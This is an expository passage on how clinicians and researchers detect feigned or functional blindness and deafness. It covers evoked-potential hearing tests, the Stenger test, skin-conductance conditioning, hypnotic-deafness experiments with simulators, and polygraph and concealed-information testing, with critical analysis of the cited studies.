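A single evoked potential is hard to see among the brain's other activity. A computer can extract it by averaging many recordings, because the response comes at a fixed time after each sound and the other activity does not. If the response measures 5 microvolts and the other activity typically 20, averaging 100 recordings divides the other activity by √100, or 10. This reduces it to about 2 microvolts, while the response stays at 5.

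Cody and Bickford (1965) compared hearing thresholds measured from evoked potentials with ordinary thresholds in 20 adults with normal hearing. The two thresholds were identical for 43% of the tones, 5 decibels apart for another 40%, and never more than 15 decibels apart. Audiologists can now choose between several objective tests. The auditory brainstem response test uses electrodes on the head to record electrical activity in the first few thousandths of a second after a click. In the steady-state response test, a tone pulsates at a regular rate and a computer checks the brain's activity for the same rhythm, one pitch at a time. A third test uses a small microphone to record otoacoustic emissions, faint sounds that a healthy inner ear produces.

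These methods changed what examiners expected when a claim was disputed. WorldVista's *AUDIO WKS TEXT* (2010), a worksheet for examining veterans' hearing, requires examiners to combine behavioural tests with other estimates of the hearing threshold when results are inconsistent.

*Evidence for the Necessity of Objective Hearing Tests in Cochlear Implantation Assessment* (Gáborján, Kondé and colleagues, 2025) describes a Budapest clinic that tested everyone this way before giving them a cochlear implant, a device that surgeons place in the inner ear of people with severe hearing loss. Of 209 candidates over the age of six, 11 had functional hearing loss. Their reported thresholds averaged 60 decibels worse than their steady-state thresholds, and four of them had normal hearing. Another of the 11 had appeared completely unable to understand speech, but the recordings showed only mild loss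 in one ear and moderate loss in the other. Without the recordings, surgeons might have operated, which would have changed the inner ear permanently.

The clinic treated a gap of more than 20 decibels as significant. Gáborján and colleagues cite evidence that over 85% of steady-state thresholds fall within 20 decibels of the reported threshold, so up to 15% of single comparisons could exceed the limit through measurement error. Averaging four pitches reduces this error, and a gap of 60 decibels is too large for it to explain.

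The newer tests record evoked potentials, which also occur in people who are asleep, so they can show that the ear and brain processed a tone without showing that the person heard it. A conditioned skin response is harder to obtain, but healthy people acquire one reliably only when they notice the stimulus and learn what it predicts. When the older method works, it therefore gives somewhat better evidence of whether the factory worker hears the tone. A clinic that mainly wants to know his hearing threshold loses little by abandoning the older method.

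### A skin test without shocks

In *Galvanic skin response in auditory threshold evaluation, preliminary report*, Neri, Neri and colleagues (2024) recorded skin conductance in 20 consecutive patients during an ordinary hearing test at an Italian hospital. They describe no shock or conditioning. In 18 patients, skin conductance rose two or three seconds after the tones they heard but not after the tones they did not hear. In one of the other two, it varied chaotically throughout, and the other sweated too much for a usable recording.

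Neri and colleagues suggest that the method could yield an "irrefutable document" of a person's hearing, even for people who simulate a loss. Their experiment cannot support this because they do not identify any of the patients as feigning, so it does not show how the skin responds when someone hears a tone and denies it. In an ordinary hearing test the patient also has to signal each tone he hears, and deciding to respond can itself make people sweat. The rises may therefore have followed the patients' answers rather than the sounds. If so, a man who had decided to ignore every tone below 70 decibels might produce weaker rises to those tones, or none.

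The sample recording that Neri and colleagues print also shows how uncertain a threshold is. One patient's skin responded to a 35-decibel tone the first time but not the next two times. They set the threshold at 40 decibels, where all three tones produced a response. This is reasonable, but another examiner might have chosen 35. Neri and colleagues do not report how closely the skin and ordinary thresholds agreed across the 18 patients, and an insurer would need that figure.

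### The same tone in both ears

When someone claims deafness in only one ear, audiologists can use the Stenger test, which needs no electrodes. If the same tone plays in both ears, people notice it only in the ear where it sounds louder. Suppose a woman's right ear is normal and she says she hears nothing below 60 decibels in her left. The audiologist plays the tone at 20 decibels in the right ear and 40 in the left. If her left ear is as poor as she reports, she hears the tone on the right and says so. If her left ear is normal and she is feigning, she hears the tone only on the left and keeps silent, even though she should have heard it easily with her right ear.

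*A Critique of the Stenger Test* proposes an innocent explanation. Sound in the left ear might tighten muscles in both middle ears and muffle the right ear, so that she truly hears nothing. But these muscles usually tighten only for sounds far louder than 40 decibels, and the critique presents the idea as a hypothesis, without measurements of the muscles in such patients.

Its figures on how well the test performs are more damaging. In one group of 225 patients with nonorganic loss, the test was applicable to only 57% and labelled only half correctly. Other reports put detection at 42%, 48% and 100%. Many of these trials used healthy volunteers who pretended to be deaf in one ear, and Ventry warned against assuming that real patients behave like them.

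### Three patients

Some physicians and psychologists examined single patients in more detail, usually by measuring movements instead of sweat. In 1933 Louis Cohen, Ernest Hilgard and G. R. Wendt measured the blinks of a patient with hysterical blindness. They tested whether a light altered the blink that another stimulus produced a moment later, and whether they could condition the patient to blink at a light. They found that light affected the patient's blinks even when the patient reported not seeing it. The patient's nervous system had therefore registered the light but, as with the man without a visual cortex, the blinks alone could not show that the patient saw it.

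John Paul Brady and Detlev Lind (1961) used rewards instead of shocks with a man whose blindness had no known physical cause. He earned a reward if he pressed a button between 18 and 21 seconds after his previous press. At first he had to judge the time without help, but then they switched on a light when it was time to press. He eventually used the light to time his presses and later said he could see. Brady and Lind believed he had hysterical blindness and saw the procedure as a possible treatment. Unlike sweating, pressing a button is voluntary, so a determined impostor could have ignored the light and kept guessing the time.

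Hanus Grosz and Joseph Zimmerman (1965) tested the same man again. They showed him three triangles, and he had to press the switch for the one that was upside down. He was right less often than the third of the time expected of someone who sees nothing, so he was using what he saw to avoid the right answer. He then learned from someone working with the experimenters that his doctors expected a blind person to get more right, and his score rose to about a third.

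This makes feigning more plausible, since he changed his answers to match what he had just learned about blind people. Brady replied in 1966 with the note *Hysteria versus malingering*. Both sides could accept that the man's visual system worked and that his beliefs about blindness influenced his answers, but they disagreed about whether he knew what he was doing. Someone convinced that he is blind may also avoid answers that would contradict this belief, without admitting to himself that he is doing so. The scores cannot rule this out, though the more precisely a patient adjusts his answers to a hint, the harder it is to believe that he does so unknowingly.

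Malmo, Davis and Barza (1952) recorded the muscle activity of a patient with total hysterical deafness and found that loud sound could still trigger a muscular reaction. This startle depends on pathways low in the brain, so it is good evidence that the ear works but only weak evidence that the patient hears. If the reaction fades when the sound repeats, habituation could explain this as well as deliberate suppression could.

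### Why the mismatch does not reveal feigning

A man with functional deafness and a man faking deafness can both report hearing nothing below 70 decibels while recordings show their brains responding to sounds at 30 decibels, so the recordings cannot be used to tell which of them knows that he hears.

Repeating the hearing test does not settle whether a patient is faking deafness. Someone who is faking can press the button only when a tone reaches a certain loudness, and so give nearly the same threshold each time. An honest patient's threshold may vary between tests, normally by 5 to 10 decibels according to *A Critique of the Stenger Test*.

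In practice, clinicians often decide from the patient's situation. Gáborján and colleagues excluded anyone who might gain from the diagnosis, such as people seeking disability support, and called the remaining cases functional, without directly assessing whether patients were deceiving them. This is a cautious way to choose patients for a study, but along with people feigning deafness, it would exclude a man with functional deafness who applied for a disability pension. Their low number of cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common functional loss is among claimants.

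Some clinicians use a scheme by Austen and Lynch (2004) that adds a third category, factitious disorder, to malingering and conversion disorder. People with factitious disorder deliberately fake symptoms to receive care. Austen and Lynch place the categories on a continuum and accept that a patient may move between them. Sohmer and colleagues likewise describe patients with both conscious and unconscious components, and others who exaggerated a small or moderate physical loss. They suggest that some soldiers with combat stress first lost hearing temporarily because of the noise of battle, then unconsciously exaggerated this real loss.

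A psychological difference between functional patients and everyone else might help with testing. Scarpina, Melzi and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit and Implicit Components of the Emotional Processing in Non-organic Vision Loss*, looked for such a difference in two women who had lost their side vision. With correction, both could still read the smallest lines of an eye chart, and extensive examinations found no damage that explained the loss. The first woman's loss was unchanged six years after it began. Faces appeared to the left or right of a central cross, and the women pressed a key when a face showed a particular emotion. Compared with 25 healthy volunteers, both had a selective difficulty recognizing fear, and they also called other expressions fearful. But on a questionnaire, they reported no unusual difficulty identifying their own emotions.

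The result comes from only two patients, and difficulty with fearful faces also occurs in other psychiatric conditions. Labelling other faces fearful could reflect a lenient criterion for saying "fear", poorer recognition, or both. More importantly here, Scarpina and colleagues did not test anyone who was faking blindness. A person under investigation for fraud might also be anxious and perform differently with fearful faces. Researchers could follow up the result, but an examiner cannot use it to decide whether a patient is honest.

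### How often doctors record feigning, and about whom

In *Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder* (2025), Berlot, Pollak and colleagues searched an international network of health records for people newly diagnosed with functional neurological disorder, which includes seizures, weakness and other symptoms as well as sensory loss. Of the 143,471 people they found, 2.2% also had a record of malingering, factitious disorder or both.

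They then compared how often doctors recorded malingering after different diagnoses. The rate was 1.36% for functional disorder, 0.42% for depression and 0.17% for multiple sclerosis. People with functional disorder may fake more often, or doctors may suspect them more readily because their symptoms can look voluntary and tests find no damage. The records can't show which, because they contain doctors' conclusions rather than independently confirmed cases. Doctors may also avoid writing down a suspicion they can't prove, which would make feigning look rarer than it is.

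Some patterns suggest bias. Among people with functional disorder, doctors recorded malingering more often in men, in Black patients and in patients with a history of stigmatised illnesses such as HIV, viral hepatitis and sexually transmitted diseases. These patients might see doctors more often and so have more chances to be labelled. Berlot and colleagues tried to allow for this by including less stigmatised illnesses that need similar care, such as urinary infections to compare with sexually transmitted ones. The comparison makes bias more plausible but doesn't prove it. The proportion of functional patients with a malingering record fell between 2018 and 2023, perhaps because doctors had learned more about the disorder.

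### The cost of a wrong accusation

*A Critique of the Stenger Test* quotes the audiologist F. N. Martin, who warned that labels implying deliberate falsification are "difficult to expunge and may be tragically unjust". If a patient has such a label in his records, the next doctor may doubt a new symptom before examining it. The patient may also lose income while he appeals. The critique describes American army doctors who resorted to sodium pentothal, a drug then known as truth serum, when they could not resolve a suspected case.

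Suspicion can also lead patients to exaggerate. Berlot and colleagues note that people with functional disorder may exaggerate because they feel nobody takes them seriously. A patient who does this will look more like an impostor at the next examination, even if the original symptom was real.

A wrong label can also end the search for a physical cause. Scarpina and colleagues acknowledge that normal results may only mean the tests were not sensitive enough, and they treat vision loss as functional "until proven otherwise". The examiner should write down what she measured, such as "reported threshold 70 decibels, steady-state threshold 30", and recommend follow-up. An insurer can use these measurements to question the size of the claimed loss, and she doesn't have to say whether the patient lied. If someone wants an opinion on that, *A Critique of the Stenger Test* recommends that a psychiatrist,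 psychologist, neurologist and ear specialist reach the diagnosis together.

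## Testing people hypnotised not to see or hear

A patient's blindness usually lasts throughout the examination, so the examiner can't compare the patient's responses with and without it. But a hypnotist can suggest blindness to a volunteer and restore his sight a few minutes later. The examiner can then train the volunteer while he says he sees both lights, test him while he says he sees neither, and test him again once his sight is back.

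Suppose his response to blue exceeds his response to yellow by 0.30 microsiemens before the suggestion and by 0.05 during it. Extinction alone could cause that drop. If the difference rises to 0.25 when the hypnotist lifts the suggestion, without another shock, extinction is a poor explanation. Hypnosis may also have caused the drop by relaxing him so much that he hardly sweated at anything. To check this, the examiner needs to run more trials with him hypnotised but told that he sees normally.

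Only some people can take part. In *On the construct of hypnosis*, Orne (1980) estimates that a standard hypnotic procedure affects about 15% of people profoundly and 5 to 10% hardly at all. Laboratories measure this responsiveness, called hypnotisability, by counting how many suggestions on a fixed list a person responds to.

### The wish to please

In an earlier chapter, *Problems and research areas* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne explained why such subjects are hard to interpret. A hypnotised subject responds to hints as well as explicit suggestions, and a hypnotist testing a hypothesis may give hints without knowing it.

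Orne demonstrated this on a psychology class. He secretly told two hypnotised students that their dominant hand would go rigid whenever they were under hypnosis. Their hands went rigid when he hypnotised them in front of the class, and he said in his lecture that this was typical. When he later hypnotised other members of the class, some of them developed a rigid dominant hand too. Similarly, a volunteer who guesses that a deaf person should ignore a buzzer may ignore it.

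By 1980 Orne no longer thought that hypnosis makes people more obedient. When he asked students at lectures to hand over a left shoe, a watch or a wallet, they all did so without being hypnotised. Volunteers in experiments were just as willing. An examiner can therefore expect any volunteer, hypnotised or not, to have a strong wish to help.

### The early experiments

Helge Lundholm (1928) paired a sound with an electric shock until the sound alone made his subject pull away. When he suggested deafness to the sound, the movement stopped. Milton Erickson (1938) used a similar procedure with two subjects. They learned to withdraw a hand at a sound that signalled a shock, stopped doing so while they were hypnotically deaf, and started again when he restored their hearing.

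Lundholm and Erickson recorded a movement, which a subject who wanted to act deaf could have held back, so these results don't prove that the sound no longer registered. Franz, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Suggested deafness during hypnosis and simulation of hypnosis* that Erickson also offered several explanations, including inattention and habituation, without testing any of them rigorously.

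Robert Sears (1932) also recorded skin responses, but he paired nothing with a shock. He pressed a sharp point against the calves of seven subjects after suggesting that one leg was numb. On the numb side they reported no pain and almost stopped grimacing, but their skin response fell by only about a fifth. Their nervous systems clearly still registered the point, much as those of the patients in *Organic and Hysterical Anesthesia* registered pinpricks. Sears also asked his subjects to suppress their reactions deliberately, and the results looked quite unlike those of suggested numbness. This is evidence against simple acting, though people told to suppress a reaction may try less hard than people who want to seem hypnotised.

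Theodore Barber and David Calverley (1964) tested suggested deafness in a way that is difficult to cheat. They played people's speech back to them through earphones after a short delay, which makes anyone who hears it stumble and slow down. Subjects who said suggestion had made them deaf stumbled too, so the sound was reaching the parts of the brain that control speech.

Frank Pattie (1935) told five hypnotised subjects that they were blind in one eye, then tested them with methods that eye doctors use to catch malingerers. In one kind of test, the subject reads letters in several colours through a different coloured filter over each eye, so that each eye sees only some of the letters and the subject can't easily tell which eye is seeing which. Someone who is blind in the left eye misses the letters visible only to that eye, but someone who is pretending has to guess which letters to leave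 out. Four of the five subjects were found to be using both eyes. The fifth passed many tests before failing a difficult one with filters. When Pattie questioned her further, she described the tricks she had used, and it emerged that she had practised between sessions, although she had nothing to gain but a successful experiment. Pattie's results do not show whether the other four believed that they were blind in one eye.

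### Simulators

Orne's solution was to add subjects who only pretended to be hypnotised. He picked people whom a colleague had repeatedly failed to hypnotise. The colleague told them to fool the hypnotist, and said that the hypnotist would stop the experiment if he caught them, so they were succeeding as long as it continued. The hypnotist knew that some subjects would be faking but not which ones, so he gave both groups the same hints.

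Most of the simulators escaped detection, and they didn't flinch when experimenters pinched them or bent and squeezed a fingertip. When one of Orne's associates gave electric shocks to the leg, the simulators tolerated stronger shocks than the hypnotised subjects did. Many undergraduates can keep a still face through pain, so a still face doesn't prove numbness.

If hypnotised subjects do something that simulators do not, hints from the experimenter are unlikely to explain it. Orne's main example is a tolerance for contradiction. When asked to hallucinate a Dr B. in an empty chair, some hypnotised subjects said they saw him and could also see the chair through him. Simulators said either that they saw him or that they didn't. This difference might still have come from the people in each group, since Orne chose simulators who resisted hypnosis.

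If the two groups behave alike, the behaviour is not evidence of an altered experience, but it doesn't prove that the hypnotised subjects were faking, since an actor may limp in the same way as a man with a broken ankle. An experiment with small groups can also miss a real difference between them.

Comparing hypnotised subjects with simulators would be most useful in a conditioning experiment. Simulators who see both lights should sweat more at the blue one while claiming to see nothing. If hypnotised subjects trained in the same way sweated equally at both, pretence could hardly explain it. The available comparisons of autonomic responses are much cruder. The review *Hypnotic Modulation of Autonomic Nervous System (ANS) Activity* describes an experiment with six women under hypnosis and six feigning it, which found no substantial differences in heart rate, breathing or sweating. In another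 experiment, skin responses to tones faded faster than usual under hypnosis and more slowly during simulation. An examiner would have to allow for this, because faster habituation could be mistaken for a failure to hear the tone.

### Touches on a numb palm

Tataryn and Kihlstrom (2017), in *Hypnotic Tactile Anesthesia*, combined simulators with signal detection. They drew a circle on each student's palm and touched it with a thin filament on about half the trials. Students said whether they had felt a touch and how sure they were. The first experiment had four groups of ten students, from the least hypnotisable ("lows") to the most ("virtuosos"). In the second, ten highly hypnotisable students and nine simulators did the task, and the main experimenter did not know who was simulating.

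They measured sensitivity by the area under a curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen touch gets a more confident "yes" than a randomly chosen blank, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows averages before and during the suggestion of numbness.

| Group | "Yes" to touches | "Yes" to blanks | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lows | 76% → 78% | 13% → 8% | 0.87 → 0.89 |
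| Mediums | 72% → 66% | 19% → 8% | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| Highs | 59% → 43% | 7% → 7% | 0.79 → 0.70 |
| Virtuosos | 74% → 27% | 11% → 5% | 0.84 → 0.68 |
| Hypnotised, experiment 2 | 76% → 24% | 17% → 5% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| Simulators, experiment 2 | 68% → 17% | 7% → 3% | 0.81 → 0.67 |

Tataryn and Kihlstrom conclude that the suggestion made the virtuosos less sensitive to touch, not just more cautious about reporting it. If they had only become cautious enough to reduce their false alarms from 11% to 5%, they should still have reported about 59% of the touches, but they reported 27%.

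The simulators' area fell just as far, which makes this conclusion doubtful. Denying touches one has felt also lowers measured sensitivity. Suppose a student feels every touch but answers every blank and 64% of the touches with the same firm "no". Those touches tie with the blanks and the other 36% rank above them, so his area is 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68, the same as the virtuosos'.

At the end of the second experiment, students did the task again under the suggestion of numbness, using only two buttons. When told to say "yes" only if absolutely sure, both groups had an area of 0.57. When told to guess, the hypnotised students scored 0.62 and the simulators 0.64. Tataryn and Kihlstrom suggest that guessing let people use touches that had registered without awareness. A simpler explanation is that the students' sensitivity may not have changed, because with only two possible answers the area also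 depends on how strict a person is. An observer with a constant d′ of 1 would score about 0.58 at a criterion of 1.4 and 0.62 at a criterion of 1.0, and the students used criteria close to these.

The two groups did differ in what they said afterwards. While the simulators were still in their role, everyone told the main experimenter that the numbness had been real. A second experimenter, who had given the simulators their instructions, then interviewed everyone again. Eight of the ten hypnotised students spontaneously described a real loss of feeling, usually as numbness or tingling, compared with one of the nine simulators. Seven simulators said they had changed what they counted as a touch, but so did three of the hypnotised students, and a fourth said he had done this and lost feeling as well. So the suggestion did not work in the same way for everyone, even among people who were trying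 to be honest.

Experiments on hearing have given less consistent results. Tataryn and Kihlstrom describe an experiment by Jones and Spanos (1982) in which suggestions of deafness did not reduce sensitivity to sounds. Highly hypnotisable subjects became more sensitive, whether the suggestion was to hear worse or better.

### A wooden board and imaginary earplugs

Brain recordings do not depend on the subject's answers in the same way. Barbara Schmidt and colleagues (2017) told hypnotised volunteers that a wooden board was blocking their view of a screen on which they had to count certain shapes. Highly suggestible volunteers counted worse. The suggestion did not affect their N1, an early brain response about a tenth of a second after each shape appeared, but it reduced a later wave, the P3b. The P3b is largest when a person recognises something that matters for the task. The shapes were therefore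 still reaching the visual system, and the suggestion affected how the brain processed them afterwards.

Franz and colleagues, from the same group, applied the idea to sound and added a simulation condition. Their 48 participants, half highly hypnotisable and half barely hypnotisable, pressed a button for every high tone in a series of 500 tones. They did this under ordinary conditions, during a silent film, while hypnotised to believe that cotton plugs were blocking their ears, and while pretending to be hypnotised. The best pretenders could win up to 30 euros.

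Participants responded to 92% of the high tones in the ordinary condition, 83% during the film, 48% under hypnosis and 29% while pretending. The N1 again hardly changed. The P3b shrank about as much under hypnosis as it did when participants were pretending. This makes the smaller P3b in the board experiment difficult to interpret, since that experiment had no simulators. Deciding not to press the button makes the tones less relevant, which may be enough to reduce the P3b.

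Participants who were hardly hypnotisable picked out the high tones better under hypnosis than while pretending, presumably because the suggestion affected them less. Highly hypnotisable participants did about equally badly in both conditions, but they rated the tones as quieter only after hypnosis. They gave these ratings after each condition had ended, so they may have stopped pretending by the time they rated the simulation. The simulation was also less well controlled than Orne's, because the same people did both conditions. Of the highly hypnotisable participants, 54% said they had felt hypnotised while they were supposed to be pretending, compared with 42% of the others.

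The wording of the suggestion may also matter. Franz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a suggestion of imaginary earplugs reduced the brain's response to tones in highly hypnotisable people, but a suggestion of complete deafness increased it. Perhaps telling people that they will not hear a tone makes them listen for it.

### Is the hypnotised subject lying?

In *Is the Hypnotized Subject Lying?* (1994), Taru Kinnunen, Harold Zamansky and Martin Block tried to test directly whether hypnotised people report their experiences truthfully. They gave suggestions to highly hypnotisable subjects and to simulators, asked them whether they had really experienced the effects, and recorded their skin conductance responses as they answered, without using a conditioned stimulus. In a preliminary experiment, they had checked that people's skin responded more when they lied than when they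 told the truth. By the resulting criterion, 89% of the hypnotised subjects' reports were truthful, compared with 35% of the simulators'.

The difference is large, and it is hard to square with the idea that hypnotised subjects are knowingly playing a part in the way simulators do. But the simulators were lying about their experiences, so the criterion also passed about a third of false reports. If every honest report passes and hypnotised liars pass as often as simulators, the share of honest reports, p, follows from

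p + 0.35 × (1 − p) = 0.89

which gives p ≈ 0.83. Hypnotised liars may well pass more often than that, because they are relaxed and nobody has dared them to fool an expert. If 70% of their lies passed, p would be only 0.63. Sweating also has no special connection with lying, and simulators might sweat because they are excited by the game or afraid of being caught.

*Is the hypnotized subject complying?* (Kinnunen, 2001) describes a follow-up that deals with part of this problem. The experimenters gave some suggestions in the usual hypnotic way and urged participants to comply with others. Participants acted and spoke as if the suggestions had worked in both cases, but only their reports after the usual suggestions met the criterion for truthfulness. The measure could therefore pick out doubtful reports even when participants had not been told to fool the hypnotist. However, the urging itself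 might have made people tense, and an honest but tense person could fail the test.

### Three accounts of "I heard nothing"

Many researchers think that suggestion changes what people experience. Ernest Hilgard proposed that part of the mind continues to process a sound while an amnesia-like barrier keeps it from awareness. He described a blind student who showed no reaction to loud noises after a suggestion of deafness. When Hilgard quietly asked for a finger to rise if some part of the student could hear, a finger rose, and the student asked why it had moved. If Hilgard was right, the student could truthfully report hearing nothing, and a conditioned skin response to the noise would show processing without awareness. But Nicholas Spanos later showed that "hidden" reports include more or less than the person's ordinary reports depending on what the experimenter leads the subject to expect,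 so the raised finger may have been another response to suggestion.

Barber and Spanos put more weight on compliance and expectation. A subject who knows he is supposed to be deaf may say that he is to be helpful, and need not be lying outright. Franz and colleagues report Spanos's conclusion that highly hypnotisable subjects heard the individual sounds but came to believe by the end of an experiment that they had been deaf. Compliance and expectation would explain why suggested deafness fails so many objective tests. They explain less well why most of the hypnotised students in Tataryn and Kihlstrom's experiment stood by their reports when an interviewer invited them to tell the truth, unless the students had convinced themselves.

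According to cold control theory, a newer account, a hypnotic response is an intentional act by someone who is unaware of intending it. Palfi, Parris and colleagues, in *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, give the example of a person who hallucinates a mosquito. He intends to imagine the buzzing but mistakenly thinks he isn't intending to imagine anything, so the buzzing seems to come from outside.

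If the theory is right, people should be able to do on purpose whatever they can do under suggestion. Palfi and colleagues tested this with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink and are slowed down when the word is the name of another colour. Some highly suggestible people are slowed less after a suggestion that the words will look like a meaningless foreign script. Palfi and colleagues compared giving such people this suggestion with asking them to imagine the same thing deliberately. Both reduced the slowing, and the evidence favoured an equal reduction, although participants felt more in control when they were imagining. An earlier pilot with 33 people had given moderate evidence the other way, but the researchers had not registered its analysis in advance. In Cosmic Pancakes' *JOHN F KIHLSTROM INTERVIEW (PART 2)*, John Kihlstrom, the co-author of the touch experiments,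 says that people are poor at forgetting part of a list they have already learned when simply told to, and he distinguishes this from the amnesia that follows a hypnotic suggestion.

Under cold control theory, a report can be both sincere and false. Suppose a volunteer has learned that a tone signals a shock, and a hypnotist then suggests that he is deaf. He deliberately turns his attention to an imagined silence without knowing it. When the examiner asks what happened, he says, "I wasn't trying to ignore it. The sound just went away." The first sentence is false, but he believes it. The second may be roughly true if ignoring the tone made it fainter. If he heard the tone clearly and still sincerely says that he heard nothing, he must also be mistaken about his own hearing. That goes further than the simplest version of the theory, in which people are wrong only about their intentions.

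His skin could respond to the tone in any of these cases. He would also probably pass Kinnunen's test, because he is not aware of telling a lie that would make him sweat.

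## From a registered stimulus to a judgement about honesty

Kinnunen's test relies on people sweating more when they lie than when they tell the truth. Many people do, but they also sweat more when frightened, embarrassed or surprised. To judge whether the blind man in our example is lying, the examiner has to work out what made him sweat, and then how likely an honest man would be to do the same.

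### No response belongs to lying alone

People have long hoped to detect lies from bodily reactions. In ancient China, a suspect had to give his statement with a mouthful of rice, which is harder when fear has dried the mouth. An honest man who feared the court would have had the same difficulty.

Martin Orne, who brought simulators into hypnosis research, also studied lie detection. In *On the detection of deception* (1972), Orne, Thackray and Paskewitz write that nobody has identified a physiological response unique to lying. The changes that examiners look for also accompany anxiety, stress and arousal of any kind. In *Using Conditioning to Elicit Skin Conductance Responses to Deception*, Tomash and Reed (2015) describe the absence of a unique response as the consensus, even among supporters of lie detection.

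The polygraph, or "lie detector", records breathing, skin conductance and a rough measure of blood pressure. None of these reveals a lie by itself, so the examiner compares responses to different questions. In the most common procedure, she asks about the crime ("Did you take the money?") and about some general misdeed ("Have you ever lied to stay out of trouble?"). A guilty person should react more to the question about the crime. An innocent person is supposed to worry more about the general misdeed, but someone wrongly suspected of theft has good reason to worry about the theft. William Iacono and Christopher Patrick (1997) summarised four studies by social scientists, in which examiners correctly classified about 88% of guilty people but only 57% of innocent ones.

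The size of the response does not separate liars from honest people either. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception* describes an experiment in which participants tried to persuade others that they had done well. Participants sweated most when they knew this was false, least when they knew it was true, and an intermediate amount when they did not know. A medium-sized response after "I saw nothing" could therefore come from a calm liar or from an honest person who isn't sure what he saw.

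### The flash, the colour and the answer

When the man sweats on a blue trial, he may be reacting to the flash itself, to recognising the colour that brings the shock, or to the strain of denying that he saw it. If the examiner asks immediately after the flash what he saw, these responses all come within a few seconds and overlap.

She can space the events out. Suppose the blue light comes on at second 0, she asks her question at second 15, and he answers at second 16. Skin responses usually begin one to four seconds after their cause. A response that begins at second 2 can't come from his answer, although he may already be bracing himself for the question. One that begins at second 18 probably comes from the question or the answer.

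To test whether the bracing matters, she can tell him before some blocks that she will ask nothing. If blue still produces the largest response, that response does not depend on his expecting to deny seeing it. She can also dictate his answers, so that he says "yes" after every flash in one block and "no" after every flash in another, without deceiving anyone. If the response to blue is equally large in both blocks, saying "no" adds nothing to it. She should alternate these blocks, because extinction would otherwise weaken the response in whichever came last.

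A response to the act of denying is harder to isolate. The examiner could ask the same question after flashes and after blank periods, and measure only the response that follows the answer. If the person being tested says "nothing" both times, speaking and being questioned cannot explain a difference between the responses. However, a larger response after the flashes might be left over from the flash, or come from honest doubt about whether a faint glimmer counts as seeing.

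She needs several lights to separate detecting a flash from recognising its colour, because timing does not help her do this. If he responds equally to five colours but not to blank periods, his body has registered that something came on. If he responds most to blue, it has also distinguished blue from the other colours and linked it with the shock. Neither result yet shows whether he is lying.

### A letter opener among other weapons

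Police in some countries use a test that does not try to detect lying. David Lykken devised it in 1959 as the guilty knowledge test, and most researchers now call it the concealed information test. The examiner needs a detail that only the culprit and the investigators know. Orne and colleagues give the example of a victim stabbed with a letter opener, which the police have kept from the public. The examiner asks the suspect whether the weapon was a kitchen knife, a razor, a letter opener, a pair of scissors or a screwdriver. A suspect who doesn't know the weapon should respond about equally to all five, while the culprit should respond most to the letter opener.

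When a question offers five possible answers, an innocent suspect has a one-in-five chance of responding most to the right one. With ten such questions, the chance that he does so every time is 1/5¹⁰, or about one in ten million. This assumes that the answers are equally plausible. If the victim died at his desk, an innocent suspect might well guess that the weapon was a letter opener, so the examiner should try the questions on people who know nothing about the case.

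In 11 laboratory studies published between 1959 and 1994, the test correctly identified 59% to 100% of people who had the guilty knowledge, with a median of 88%. It correctly cleared 71% to 100% of people without it, with a median of 100%. It therefore wrongly implicates fewer innocent people than the usual polygraph procedure. These figures come mostly from small experiments in which the researchers knew exactly what each participant had learned, whereas a real burglar may not have noticed the colour of the safe. Suspects can also interfere with the test. In an experiment by Charles Honts and colleagues (1996), pressing the toes to the floor or counting backwards by sevens reduced its accuracy from 85% to 25%.

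The test detects recognition. The cleaner who found the body would respond to the letter opener, and so would a suspect who had heard about it from a careless detective, but both could truthfully deny killing anyone. If the cleaner had told the police that she saw the letter opener, her response would not indicate concealment either.

In a demonstration with playing cards, a volunteer picks one of six cards and says "no" as the examiner names each in turn. Under suitable conditions, his skin responds most to the card he picked. His "no" to that card is false, but the examiner told him to say it, so he is hardly deceiving her. Orne and colleagues describe the response as an effect of having chosen the card, which gives it an importance the other five lack. Polygraph examiners have used this demonstration to convince suspects that the machine is infallible, and made sure it worked by finding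 out beforehand which card the suspect had chosen.

The examiner's test with five coloured lights has the same structure. The shocks give blue the importance that the murder gives the letter opener, and the chance of a lucky hit is again one in five. She could do without shocks by showing the man his wife's face among those of four strangers. If his skin responded most to his wife's face, that would be evidence that it had registered, but not that he knew he was looking at her, since people with prosopagnosia may respond to a familiar face without knowing whose it is.

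### Pairing the lie with the shock

If lying has no bodily response of its own, an experimenter could try to condition one. Tomash and Reed tried this with 48 students who played ten rounds of a game like Cluedo against a computer. In each round, the students first memorised pictures of a murderer and a weapon. The computer then showed them three suspects and three weapons, one at a time, and asked whether each was the right one. They had to tell the truth about the weapons, but deny that the murderer was guilty and accuse an innocent suspect instead. Each round therefore contained two lies and four truthful answers.

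Tomash and Reed gave some students a shock three seconds after every lie, and others after 60% of their lies. In each group, half the students received a shock that they had called uncomfortable but not painful. For the other half, the researchers halved the current, so the students could barely feel it. In the last five rounds, skin responses were larger after lies than after truthful answers, and the gap was significantly wider with the strong shock. With the weak shock, it fell just short of significance. How often a shock followed a lie made no detectable difference.

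Tomash and Reed conclude that lying itself had become the signal for the shock, but their experiment supports this only weakly. The students lied about two of every three suspects and never about a weapon, so they could have learned to sweat at suspects rather than at lying. The shock itself could also have enlarged the measured responses, because a response counted if it began within four seconds of the answer, and it could still be rising when the shock began to take effect. Among students who received a shock after every lie, this could have affected every lie scored. But the gap between lies and truthful answers should then have been wider in those students than in the ones who received fewer shocks, and it was not. Finally, the main tests use 86 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations available for estimating random variation. Forty-eight people in four groups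 should leave 44, so the p-values are doubtful.

The game could have separated lying from recognition. In each round a student accused one innocent suspect and truthfully cleared another. The student had no special memory of either, so a larger response to the accused suspect than to the cleared one would point to the lie. The right weapon was familiar but called for a truthful "yes", so a larger response to it than to the other weapons would point to recognition. Tomash and Reed averaged all the lies together and all the truthful answers together, so their averages don't show either comparison.

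They suggest that such training before a polygraph test might make it more accurate, but acknowledge that they tested no innocent people and that real lies may differ from lies in a game. The second problem is serious for the examiner of our blind man. She could shock him for lying about cards, but she would not know whether his sweating after "I saw nothing" came from a lie, from fear of another shock or from being questioned again.

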